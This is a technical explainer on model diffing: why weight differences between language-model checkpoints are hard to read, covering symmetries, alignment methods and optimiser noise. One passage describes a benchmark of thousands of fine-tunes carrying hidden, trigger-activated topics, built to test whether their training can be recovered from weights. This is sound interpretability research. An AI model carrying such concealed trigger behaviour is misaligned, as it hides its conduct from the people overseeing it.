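# Why raw weight differences in neural networks are hard to interpret

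## What a weight difference is and what reading one would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets their values. Each copy of the weights that engineers save during training is called a checkpoint. If two checkpoints have the same layout, the earlier can be subtracted from the later, number by number, to get a weight difference, an exact record of how the first set of weights has to change to become the second. The study of what changed between two models is called model diffing, and the weight difference looks like the obvious place to start. Computing it takes minutes and doesn't require the training data or running either network.

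A weight difference consists of billions of small numbers without labels. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes such differences as "not generally interpretable", and few people in the field would disagree. They are hard to interpret mostly because of how training produces the numbers.

### The matrices and what passes through them

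Most weights are entries in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A layer takes in a vector x (a list of numbers), multiplies it by its weight matrix W and outputs another vector, z = Wx. The entry in row i and column j of W sets how strongly the j-th input number contributes to the i-th output number. The vectors that layers produce for a given input are called activations. Activations vary with the input, but only training changes the weights.

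Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing itself. Attention layers carry information from the streams of earlier tokens to those of later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each token separately, through a wide row of hidden units. Both kinds of layer read from the stream through reading matrices and add their result to it through a writing matrix.

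*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sorts the matrices of a recent Qwen model into those that write to the residual stream and those that read from it. The attention output projection and the MLP's "down" projection write, and every other matrix in a block reads. Column j of a writing matrix is the direction that hidden unit j adds to the stream when it is active. Changing a writing matrix therefore alters what the network adds to the stream, while changing a reading matrix alters what the network responds to.

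The weight difference, ΔW, is the later version of a weight matrix minus the earlier one, computed separately for each matrix. A seven-billion-weight Llama model has seven such matrices in each of its 32 layers, so its layers have 224 differences.

### How training builds the difference

Training runs text through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network predicts the next token badly. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single matrix W and a single token, the entry W_ij affects only the output z_i, in proportion to the input x_j. If the loss rises with z_i at the rate δ_i, it rises with W_ij at the rate δ_i · x_j. These rates form the outer product δxᵀ, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of x and every column a multiple of δ. A step of plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of this matrix from W. This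 is the same as adding exᵀ, where e = −ηδ is the error signal.

Over a training run with N tokens the steps add up:

ΔW = e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_N x_Nᵀ

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces this identity to work from the 1960s and explains how the weight change affects the output for a new input x. The change adds ΔWx, the sum of the old error signals, each multiplied by the dot product of its training input with x. Training inputs that resemble x therefore contribute a lot, and those at right angles to it contribute nothing. If x is at right angles to every training input, the output is the same as with the old matrix, however large ΔW is.

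The weight change from a single training step is fairly easy to interpret. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) show in *Backward Lens* that the gradient of a weight matrix for a prompt of n tokens is a sum of n outer products, so a matrix with millions of entries can be written as n pairs of vectors. They edited a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The gradient of the first MLP matrix consisted of copies of the layer's input vectors, and mapping it to the model's vocabulary gave "team". The gradient of the second MLP matrix pushed the layer's output towards the vector for "Paris".

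A weight difference is hard to interpret partly because it adds together the contributions of all the training tokens. Suppose a fine-tune runs over a million tokens and changes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Listing every error signal and input would take about 8.2 billion numbers, but the matrix holds only 16.8 million, roughly one for every 490. Irie and his co-authors point out that a system that kept the full list would forget nothing. The matrix stores only the sum, and very many different lists have the same sum.

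In practice, most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by a running estimate of its usual gradient size, so the weight difference is not an exact sum of raw outer products. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, also adds a term that does not come from any token.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) show in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that the formula still holds well enough to be useful. They had the weights of a base model and of the same model after fine-tuning with Adam, but none of the fine-tuning data. Their method labels public text with the fine-tuned model, then selects passages one by one so that their summed gradients point along the weight difference. On a four-way news classification task, a model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen this way reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random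 passages labeled the same way and 88% for the true data. On a task with fourteen classes, the method got from 40% to 60%, compared with 88% for the true data.

So the difference holds usable information about the data, but the passages Morris and his co-authors chose with it were only a working substitute for the real training set. By a standard measure of distance between texts, they were hardly any closer to that set than random passages were (1.07 against 1.11). *WARP* (2026) estimates something coarser, the proportions in which a fine-tune mixed its data sources. On GPT-2-Small, its estimates were better along an artificial smooth path between the two endpoints than along the real saved checkpoints (an error of 0.117 against 0.138). The paper attributes this to the noise of actual training, which comes from small random batches, changing step sizes and the order of the data.

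### Splitting a difference into directions

Since nobody can recover the original list, people who read weights usually use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which exists for any matrix. It writes ΔW as a sum of outer products σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in which the input directions v are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions u, and the strengths σ run from largest to smallest. For an input vector m, each term adds σ(v·m)u to the output, so v is a pattern to match, u is what the layer adds when the pattern is there, and σ is the gain.

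A two-by-two case can be done by hand. Let the entries be in thousandths:

```
  ΔW            σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ          σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

 3   0         1.5   1.5         1.5  -1.5
          =                 +
 4   5         4.5   4.5        -0.5   0.5
```

The first piece has strength 6.7. It responds when both inputs are active together, and it mostly raises the second output. The second piece has strength 2.2 and responds to the first input minus the second. The first piece makes up 90% of the difference, measured by squared entries, so dropping the second would change the matrix only slightly, though it might lose some of the behaviour.

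Two different training histories can produce exactly this ΔW. In one, the layer saw the input (1, 0) with error signal (3, 4), and then (0, 1) with error signal (0, 5). In the other, it saw (1, 1) with (1.5, 4.5), and then (1, −1) with (1.5, −0.5). The SVD returns the directions of the second history even if the first one happened, because it always returns directions at right angles to each other, and the error signals (3, 4) and (0, 5) are not at right angles. Singular directions summarize the sum of the updates and need not match anything in the training data.

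The zero in the top right corner also doesn't show whether training ever changed that entry. No token changed it in the first history, but in the second, one token raised it by 1.5 and the next lowered it by 1.5.

Petrowitsch and his co-authors describe two further properties that matter in practice. First, a singular direction has no sign, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged. A reader therefore can't tell from the SVD alone whether training pushed towards a direction or away from it. Second, only one side of each pair lies in the residual stream, which is u for a writing matrix and v for a reading matrix. The other side is a pattern over one layer's internal units, which nothing outside that layer uses.

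### What would count as a reading

One can easily produce a plausible explanation of a matrix and still have trouble telling whether it is right. Goel et al. make the vague aim of understanding a weight difference testable by defining a task called WeightDiffQA. Given a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a natural-language question about how the two differ, the task is to answer the question correctly. Understanding the difference means answering accurately, and understanding it comprehensively means doing so for any question.

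The attraction of this definition is that the reverse problem is easy. Finding out what an unknown fine-tune learned is hard, but anyone can decide on an answer first and then train a model to fit it. Goel and colleagues built 4,760 fine-tunes, each with its own hidden topic behind its own code. One version of Qwen3-8B, for instance, works basketball into its replies when a message opens with "Your SEP code is 432…", and otherwise behaves like any assistant. The correct answer to "What topic were you trained on?" exists before anyone opens the weights. (They used most of these pairs to train a model that describes its own changes.)

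The task does not require looking at the weights, which seems right because it allows weight-based methods to be compared with simply talking to the model. Talking works badly for these hidden topics. In one test, fine-tuned models answered twenty ordinary questions without the code, and a second model guessed the topic from their replies. The guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale.

However, the answer key covers only what the builder meant to put in. A fine-tune on basketball may also make replies shorter or more cheerful, and a method that reported this would be correct but get no credit. Planted differences are also much simpler than real ones, as Goel and his co-authors stress, because each involves one hidden topic and one question. A method that claims to read weights must score well on them, but doing so is far from reading what a commercial post-training run did.

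### Where the two sets of weights came from

How much a subtraction is worth depends heavily on the relation between the two networks.

Subtracting weights is most reliable when comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base model, because hidden unit 517 in one is a slightly altered version of hidden unit 517 in the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, tested this on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. For each pair, they matched every hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checked whether the matching kept the original order. It did for all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and a descendant trained on 750 billion more tokens, but not for independently trained models. Models fine-tuned from the same weights also tend to stay close to each other. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports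 that performance doesn't drop anywhere on the straight line between two such models. A reader can therefore trust that the subtraction compares corresponding units, unless somebody has shuffled them after training. The result is still hard to interpret because it consists of small changes to nearly all the weights.

Two checkpoints of one long training run also share their units, but far more training separates them. *REEF* (2024) reports that, by one weight-based measure, similarity to Llama-2-7b was 0.50 for a model with 13 billion tokens of further training and 0.26 for one with 500 billion. This is compatible with the result of Zhu and colleagues, since a unit's weights can change a lot and still be closer to their earlier values than to any other unit's weights. Drift and noise are the worst obstacle in this case, especially if the first checkpoint is an early one. *The Butterfly Effect*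 (2025) reports that small disturbances can lead a run that starts from random weights to a different solution, whereas training from pre-trained weights is stable. Some of the difference between an early and a late checkpoint is therefore probably accidental and would not recur in a second run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows a model through pre-training by comparing activations instead of weights.

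Subtraction fails for two separately trained networks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its function, so two networks could compute the same thing and still have a very large ΔW. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to match the two networks' neurons before comparing them. If the architectures differ, there may be no corresponding weights to subtract. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using 100 million pairs of activations on matching text.

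### The obstacles in order

Someone who sits down with two checkpoints meets the difficulties in roughly this order:

1. The two sets of weights may use different coordinates, and then the subtraction compares unrelated things.
2. Some of the movement comes from weight decay and gradient noise and corresponds to nothing the network learned.
3. What remains is spread thinly over millions of entries, with no short list of large ones to inspect.
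4. Each entry serves many features at once (a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction), because networks store more features than they have dimensions.
5. A direction has no name, so the reader has to translate it through activations, vocabulary or a learned dictionary of features, and each of these can mislead.
6. A translation that sounds right may still be wrong, and only an experiment on the model can settle it.

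## Checking that both sets of weights use the same coordinates

The difference between two weight matrices is meaningful only if each row describes the same hidden unit, on the same scale, in both. Two networks can behave identically without meeting this condition, because some changes to the weights, called symmetries, reorder or rescale the hidden units while leaving the network's function exactly the same.

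### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Take an MLP layer f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is a curved function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Row j of W₁ holds the input weights of unit j, and column j of W₂ holds its output weights. A permutation matrix P reorders the units. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives

W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPφ(W₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x)

The first step works because φ applies the same function to every unit, so reordering the units before or after applying φ gives the same result. The second step works because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

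Suppose a layer has two units and φ is a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The two units swap places:

```
                  input weights    output weight

before   unit 1      (3,  4)             2
         unit 2      (1, -2)             3

after    unit 1      (1, -2)             3
         unit 2      (3,  4)             2

ΔW       unit 1     (-2, -6)             1
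         unit 2      (2,  6)            -1
```

For the input (3, 1), the output is 2·13 + 3·1 = 29 before the swap and 3·1 + 2·13 = 29 after it, and the two versions agree on every other input too. Yet the difference between their weights has norm 9.1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is larger than the norm of all the original weights together, 6.6. Both rows of the difference in input weights are multiples of (1, 3), so an SVD returns a single direction, just as it might for one newly learned pattern. Swapping two units produces a single direction in a layer of any size.

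Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, which can be arranged in more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ different orders. The random starting weights largely determine which order a network ends up with. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* explains that the usual initialisation makes every order equally likely, and that reordering the starting weights reorders the whole training run in the same way. Nothing therefore makes two runs with different random seeds put similar units in the same places.

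Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can also leave the network's output unchanged. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α, multiplying the unit's input weights and bias by α multiplies its activation by α, and dividing its output weights by α cancels the change. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai, 2024) compares this to gauge symmetry in physics, where several descriptions represent the same physical state.

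For the unit with input weights (3, 4) and output weight 2, setting α to 10 gives new weights of (30, 40) and 0.2. On the input (1, 1), the unit contributed 7 · 2 = 14 before the change and contributes 70 · 0.2 = 14 after it. The input weights change by (27, 36) and the output weight by −1.8. The norm of this difference is about 45, more than eight times the norm of the original weights, even though the function is the same.

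Few current language models use plain ReLUs. With GELU, a smoother curve used in GPT-2, only reordering the units still leaves the layer's output unchanged. Llama and Qwen models use SwiGLU units, which multiply a gate value that passes through a curve by an "up" value that doesn't. Koike-Akino (2026) lists the symmetries of such a layer in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*. The units can be reordered, and any unit's up weights can be multiplied by a factor if its output weights are divided by the same factor, but the gate weights can't be rescaled.

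These identities hold in exact arithmetic, but real checkpoints store rounded numbers, so an arbitrary scaling would usually leave small rounding errors. Koike-Akino therefore restricts the scaling factors to powers of two, which change a number's exponent and leave its digits alone. Using reorderings, rescalings and basis changes of this kind, a search found an equivalent version of the small language model SmolLM2-135M whose compressed file was 14,416 bytes smaller. The sampled outputs were identical in every digit, which shows that the weights of a working language model can change without changing what it computes.

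### Basis changes inside attention heads

An attention head turns one token's stream vector x into a query W_Q x and another token's vector y into a key W_K y. Their dot product, the attention score, controls how much information flows from the second token to the first. A value matrix W_V extracts this information and an output matrix W_O adds it to the stream. The score is

(W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

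so only the product W_QᵀW_K matters. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves the product as it was, because Mᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity. In the same way, only the product W_O W_V affects what the head writes, so W_V can become NW_V if W_O becomes W_O N⁻¹. Whole heads can also trade places, since the layer just adds up their outputs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate a theorem that plain attention has no further symmetries, apart from special weight settings that practically never occur.

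van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts how many dimensions of weight space these basis changes take up, together with a rotation of the residual stream. For GPT-2 the total is 1,473,409, or 1.3% of the weights. This sounds negligible, but the count is a poor guide to the effect on ΔW. The rescaled ReLU unit above had only one redundant dimension out of three, and moving along it produced a difference with eight times the norm of the weights.

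Most recent language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which removes most of the query-key freedom. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes xᵀW_QᵀR(τ)W_K y, where R(τ) is the rotation for two tokens τ positions apart. Because R(τ) is between M and its inverse, they generally don't cancel.

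A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 1), so the score is 2. If M doubles the query's first coordinate and halves its second, the query becomes (2, 0.5), the key becomes (0.5, 2), and the score is still 2. Now suppose the second token moves so that RoPE turns its key by 90 degrees. The original key becomes (−1, 1), which gives a score of 0. The altered key becomes (−2, 0.5), which gives a score of −3.75. This M has therefore changed the function.

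A valid M must commute with each rotation, meaning that applying M before or after the rotation gives the same result. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which matrices meet this condition by treating each pair of coordinates as one complex number. RoPE multiplies each of these numbers by a factor of length one, whose angle changes with token position at a different rate for each pair. The only invertible matrices that commute with all these multiplications are those that multiply each complex number by its own fixed non-zero factor, which rotates and stretches that pair. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the query-key freedom from 128² = 16,384 dimensions to 128.

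Tran and colleagues prove that no other freedom remains on the query-key side. RoPE doesn't act on the value-output side, so the freedom there is unchanged. Van Nierop's count of 201 million for the 65-billion-weight LLaMA doesn't account for RoPE. When RoPE is included, the same formula gives about 118 million.

### LoRA factors

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so ΔW = BA. For any invertible M of the right size, BM and M⁻¹A have the same product. Koike-Akino gives a small example with M = diag(2, 4):

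```
      B                A              BA

 0.5   0.25         2   4           2   4
 1     0.5          4   8           4   8

      BM              M⁻¹A          same product

 1     1            1   2           2   4
 2     2            1   2           4   8
```

In a LoRA fine-tune, all the entries of B and A can change while their product BA, the weight update, stays the same. Any patterns found in A alone, or in the difference between the A matrices of two fine-tunes, therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. Multiplying the factors first avoids this problem, because the product is already a weight difference in the base model's coordinates.

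### The residual stream rotates as a whole

The coordinates of the residual stream affect nearly every matrix in the network. Suppose an invertible matrix O turns each stream vector x into Ox. If every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes OW, and every matrix W that reads from it becomes WO⁻¹, each layer receives the same inputs as before. The token vectors at the start must also be multiplied by O, and the output matrix at the end must be multiplied on the right by O⁻¹.

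Normalisation layers limit the choice of O. RMSNorm, the usual kind in recent models, divides the stream vector by a multiple of its length before passing it to the next layer. Stretching one direction would change that length and therefore the result, so O must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. RMSNorm's learned gain for each coordinate would restrict O further, but multiplying the gain into the next matrix removes this restriction. LayerNorm, the older kind, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. In van Nierop's derivation, the rotation must therefore leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. Theus and colleagues instead absorb the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which allows any orthogonal O.

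Van Nierop also shows that all layers must share one rotation, because the skip connections carry the residual stream from each layer to the next unchanged. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, find the same pattern for reorderings. Their program uses a model's code to determine which matrix axes must be reordered together. In GPT-2 Small, it finds 301 independent groups of axes: two for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLP layers, and a single one for the residual stream.

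Randomly rotating one set of weights makes the subtraction uninformative everywhere. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a randomly rotated matrix is almost at right angles to the original, so the norm of their difference is about 1.4 times the norm of the original.

Even a model's exact behaviour doesn't determine its coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove this for the last hidden layer in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. If two models give identical scores on all inputs, then under mild conditions an invertible matrix and a constant shift turn one model's final hidden states into the other's. The matrix doesn't have to be the identity, nor the shift zero.

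### Why a fine-tune keeps its base's coordinates

A fine-tune starts from the base model's weights, and ordinary training tends not to move them along a symmetry. Reorderings of the units are isolated points in weight space. To swap two units, training would have to move each to the other's position, usually through settings with higher loss, and fine-tuning normally moves the weights only a short way. This is consistent with the finding that performance stays high along the straight line between two fine-tunes of one model. Performance generally drops along the line between networks with different starting weights, as Chijiwa notes in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023).

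Rescalings and basis changes are continuous, so a fine-tune could in principle slide along them. The gradient does not push it that way, however. Let a ReLU unit have input weights w_in and output weights w_out, and let g_in and g_out be the gradients of the loss with respect to them. Scaling the unit to (αw_in, w_out/α) leaves the loss constant, so the derivative with respect to α is zero. At α = 1 this derivative is

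w_in·g_in − w_out·g_out = 0

The gradient is thus at right angles to the direction (w_in, −w_out) in which the unit would change scale. Now let training take infinitely small steps downhill, an idealisation called gradient flow, in which each weight changes at the rate −g. Then

d/dt (|w_in|² − |w_out|²) = −2(w_in·g_in − w_out·g_out) = 0

Gradient flow therefore conserves |w_in|² − |w_out|². This quantity is 25 − 4 = 21 for the unit with weights (3, 4) and 2, but 2,500 − 0.04 = 2,499.96 for the rescaled unit with weights (30, 40) and 0.2, so gradient flow can't lead from one to the other. The same is true for every α other than 1, because 25α² − 4/α² equals 21 only when α is 1. By similar arguments, gradient flow also conserves W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ in a head without RoPE and BᵀB − AAᵀ for LoRA factors.

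Real training breaks the conservation law in several ways. One is that each step has a finite size η. The terms proportional to η still cancel, but the conserved quantity changes by η²(|g_in|² − |g_out|²) at each step. Suppose the unit receives the input (1, 1) and the loss rises at rate 1 with its output. Then g_in is (2, 2) and g_out is 7. One step with η = 0.01 changes the incoming weights from (3, 4) to (2.98, 3.98) and the outgoing weight from 2 to 1.93, so the conserved quantity falls from 21 to 20.996.

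Adam breaks the law more strongly because it rescales each weight's update separately, so the step is no longer at right angles to the symmetry direction. Its first step moves each weight by almost exactly η, whatever the size of the gradient. In the example, the weights become (2.99, 3.99) and 1.99, and the quantity falls to 20.900. The change is about 24 times as large as with plain gradient descent, although the step is less than a quarter as long.

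Weight decay drives the conserved quantity towards zero. Each step multiplies all weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, and so multiplies the conserved quantity by (1 − ηλ)². A fine-tune of 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay strength of 0.1 shrinks the quantity by only 0.2%. A pre-training run of 500,000 steps with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the same decay strength shrinks it by a factor of about 10¹³.

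Checkpoints far apart in a long training run can differ noticeably in the scale of their units, even though each unit keeps the same index. A short fine-tune has too few steps to change these scales much.

### Aligning two networks before subtracting

Aligning two separately trained networks means finding the symmetry that brings one as close as possible to the other and applying it before subtracting. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa made this practical in 2022 with a method called Git Re-Basin. As Chijiwa describes it, the method looks for the reordering of hidden units that minimises the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Trying all orders is impossible, so it handles one layer at a time:

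1. Hold the order of the neighbouring layers fixed.
2. Score every pair of units, one from each network, by how well their input weights and output weights agree.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total score, a standard assignment problem that computers solve quickly.
4. Go on to another layer, and repeat until no order changes.

Researchers usually judge an alignment by measuring the loss barrier. They take different weighted averages of the two networks' weights and record how far the loss of each blended network rises above the same weighted average of the two original losses. A barrier of zero means that no blend has a higher loss than this average.

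Reordering alone doesn't get transformers to zero. Theus and colleagues added an orthogonal matrix for the residual stream and compared several ways of finding the alignment. Activation matching pairs up units that respond alike to the same data, and weight matching compares only the weights. Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and then adjusts the alignment by training it to lower the loss of blends near the midpoint. They tested small vision transformers on two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and a six-layer GPT-2-style model on books. The loss barriers were:

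| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reorderings only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Theus and his co-authors found that learned matching put heads and hidden units in essentially the same order as weight matching, and that nearly all of its gain came from small corrections to the rotation. The language model remains the hardest case. Its barrier of 0.41 means that the worst blend gives the correct next token about a third less probability, on a geometric average, than expected from the original models.

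Tran and colleagues also align the bases inside the heads. Their method first pairs heads by comparing the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which don't depend on the basis. It then searches for the basis change that brings the separate matrices of each pair closer together. For models with RoPE, it searches only the rotations and stretches that RoPE permits. In six-layer models whose first attention layer they had retrained from random weights, pairing the heads without aligning their bases left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier. The full method left about 7% to 11%.

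Results are much worse when the whole network is retrained. When Tran and his co-authors retrained all attention and MLP blocks from new random weights and aligned the results, the barrier vanished only on small datasets. It remained on ImageNet and on three large text collections (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), even after they tried many head orders and random seeds. They note that a better alignment might exist, because nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer across its layers, and there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best possible. For now, nobody can reliably align two separately trained language models of useful size.

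Even a vanishing loss barrier would show only that blends of the two networks work. To interpret ΔW, a reader needs to know whether unit 517, for example, does the same job in both networks. Learned matching optimises the blend directly, so it may find coordinates that make blending work even if the matched units do different jobs.

Chijiwa trained two networks from different starting points and tested whether a single reordering could turn the weight updates of one into those of the other. The updates matched well in two-layer networks, and the match improved as the layers got wider. In modern architectures the match was weak, or broke down after a few hundred training steps. Even with the best available reordering, then, we can infer fairly little about one network's weight changes from another's.

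### Comparing quantities that no symmetry changes

Another remedy avoids alignment by comparing invariants, quantities computed from the weights that a symmetry doesn't alter. For an attention head these are the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. Instead of subtracting the query matrices and the key matrices separately, one subtracts the products. If W_Q changes by ΔW_Q and W_K by ΔW_K, the product changes by

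ΔW_QᵀW_K + W_QᵀΔW_K + ΔW_QᵀΔW_K

Any change that came purely from the head's internal basis cancels out of this sum, but the reader can no longer tell whether the queries or the keys changed. Although that question has no answer when the networks were trained separately, it may well have one when one network is a fine-tune of the other.

The products remove only some of the arbitrariness. Heads still need to be matched across the two sets of weights. Rotating the residual stream by O also turns the query-key product P into OPOᵀ, so its entries change and only rotation-invariant quantities, such as its singular values, stay the same. With RoPE, a head has a separate product W_QᵀR(τ)W_K for every distance τ between tokens. The plain product W_QᵀW_K describes the head only at distance zero, so two heads can have the same plain product but behave differently for tokens further apart.

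MLP layers are harder to check because they apply a nonlinear function between their two weight matrices. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units doesn't change the product of these matrices, W₂W₁, but the product ignores the nonlinearity, so networks with quite different functions can share it. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives a set of invariants. Each unit's input weights and bias form a vector, and each invariant is a sum over all units whose vectors lie along the same line, where each unit contributes the length of its vector times its output weights. Two such networks are equivalent exactly when these sums and a leftover linear term agree.

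In the running example, the unit has input weights (3, 4) and output weight 2. Multiplying the length of the input weight vector by the output weight gives 5 · 2 = 10, and the rescaled version gives the same product, 50 · 0.2 = 10. If the unit is split into two copies with output weights 1.5 and 0.5, their products also add up to 7.5 + 2.5 = 10. There is no comparable test for deep transformers yet.

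Comparing activations instead of weights doesn't entirely remove the problem. Theiss and colleagues show that symmetries can add, duplicate or rescale the features in a hidden layer without affecting the output. They built pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function, but the similarities between inputs in one network's hidden layer are almost unrelated to those in the other's. This requires spare units, which large networks are likely to have.

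### Architectures with fewer symmetries

A designer can also remove symmetries before training begins. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* describes several schemes that replace each trainable matrix W with F + D⊙W, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and F and D are fixed parts of the architecture. W-asymmetric networks freeze some of each unit's weights at random values, choosing different weights for each unit. Another scheme, syre, adds a small fixed random number to every weight and slightly varies the scale of each weight. Units are then no longer interchangeable, which can lead separate training runs to put the same feature in the same place.

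Breaking the symmetry this way is less reliable than the algebra suggests, because real data rarely uses all the dimensions available to it. Suppose a unit's connection to one pixel is frozen. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so the unit can recover the missing value from them and still compute any feature that another unit could. The exact symmetry is gone, but an approximate one remains on the inputs the network actually receives. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* finds that if a feature needs much larger weights in one unit than in another, training tends to put it in the unit that needs smaller weights. If the weights needed are similar in size, separate runs can still put the feature in different units. These schemes also don't help with models that already exist.

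### How much of the difficulty this explains

Because of symmetry, the weight difference between two separately trained networks mostly reflects random differences in initialisation unless the networks are aligned first. Alignment methods are not yet good enough to fix this for large language models, so comparing activations or behaviour is the better choice there, despite the ambiguity that Theiss and colleagues found.

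Two checkpoints from one long training run have their units in the same order, but the scales and the bases inside the attention heads may have shifted. It takes little extra work to compare the products of the attention matrices and the quantities that rescaling doesn't change, as well as the raw matrices, and this shows how much of the weight change comes from such shifts.

Symmetry explains very little of the difficulty of interpreting the weight difference between a fine-tune and its own base. Zhu and colleagues ran a matching test and found the units still in their old places, and the argument from gradients gives us reason to expect that the weights also move little along the continuous symmetries. The test is still worth running on a checkpoint of unknown history, because Petrowitsch and colleagues found that weight-based readings depend on the order of the hidden units. Even when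 a fine-tune passes, so that ΔW subtracts corresponding weights, ΔW is usually still unreadable.

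## Separating what was learned from drift and noise

Even when two checkpoints share the same coordinates, their weights can differ for reasons that have little to do with learning, mainly weight decay and which examples happened to fall into which batch.

### The three parts of a difference

Most language models train with AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analyse this update in detail. For a single weight w, with learning rate η and decay strength λ, it amounts to

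w_t = (1 − ηλ)w_{t−1} − ηu_t, where u_t = m_t / (√v_t + ε)

Here m_t is a running average of recent gradients, v_t is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Applying the rule T times gives

w_T − w₀ = −(1 − s)w₀ − η Σ (1 − ηλ)^{T−t} u_t, where s = (1 − ηλ)^T

The first term is shrinkage from weight decay, which leaves only a fraction s of the starting weight. The sum contains the whole effect of the gradients. Each u_t is its average over all the batches that training could have drawn at that step, plus a deviation due to the batch it did draw. The averages add up to a consistent signal, and the deviations add up to zero-mean noise. Drift is the shrinkage and the noise together.

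A reader who knows the learning rate and weight decay strength can compute the shrinkage exactly. Separating the signal from the noise is harder, because a single training run shows only their sum.

### Why Adam makes the noise large

Suppose two weights have gradients that change sign at random from step to step, typically 0.01 in size for one and 0.000001 for the other. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the first wanders 10,000 times as far as the second. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so both weights wander equally far. The two changes then look alike in ΔW, even though the loss hardly depends on the second weight. The division stops inflating gradients only when they are as small as Adam's constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸.

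Consistent gradients move weights further than random ones. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a gradient that always points the same way moves its weight by about 10⁻⁵ per step, or 0.01 over 1,000 steps. Random steps mostly cancel, so the total movement grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Over the same 1,000 steps, a random gradient moves its weight by about 10⁻⁵ · √1,000 ≈ 0.0003.

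Most weights may have random gradients. If one weight in a thousand had a perfectly consistent gradient and the rest had random ones, the two groups would contribute about equally to the norm of ΔW after 1,000 steps. Real signals are also much weaker than a perfectly consistent gradient. If a gradient's mean is a small fraction r of its random variation, then after T steps at learning rate η, the signal is about ηTr and the noise is about η√T. The signal exceeds the noise only if r is above 1/√T, or about 3% for 1,000 steps.

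Measurements of real fine-tunes match this account surprisingly well. Altaf (2026, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*) fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of text and reported the norm of each weight difference. The runs used no weight decay, so ΔW contained only signal and noise. The table compares the measured norms with those pure noise would produce for the same number of weights and steps. The noise norms are calculated for a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ (5 × 10⁻⁶ for preference training), with a short warm-up followed by a cosine decay.

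| Training data | Steps | Norm from pure noise | Measured norm |
|---|---|---|---|
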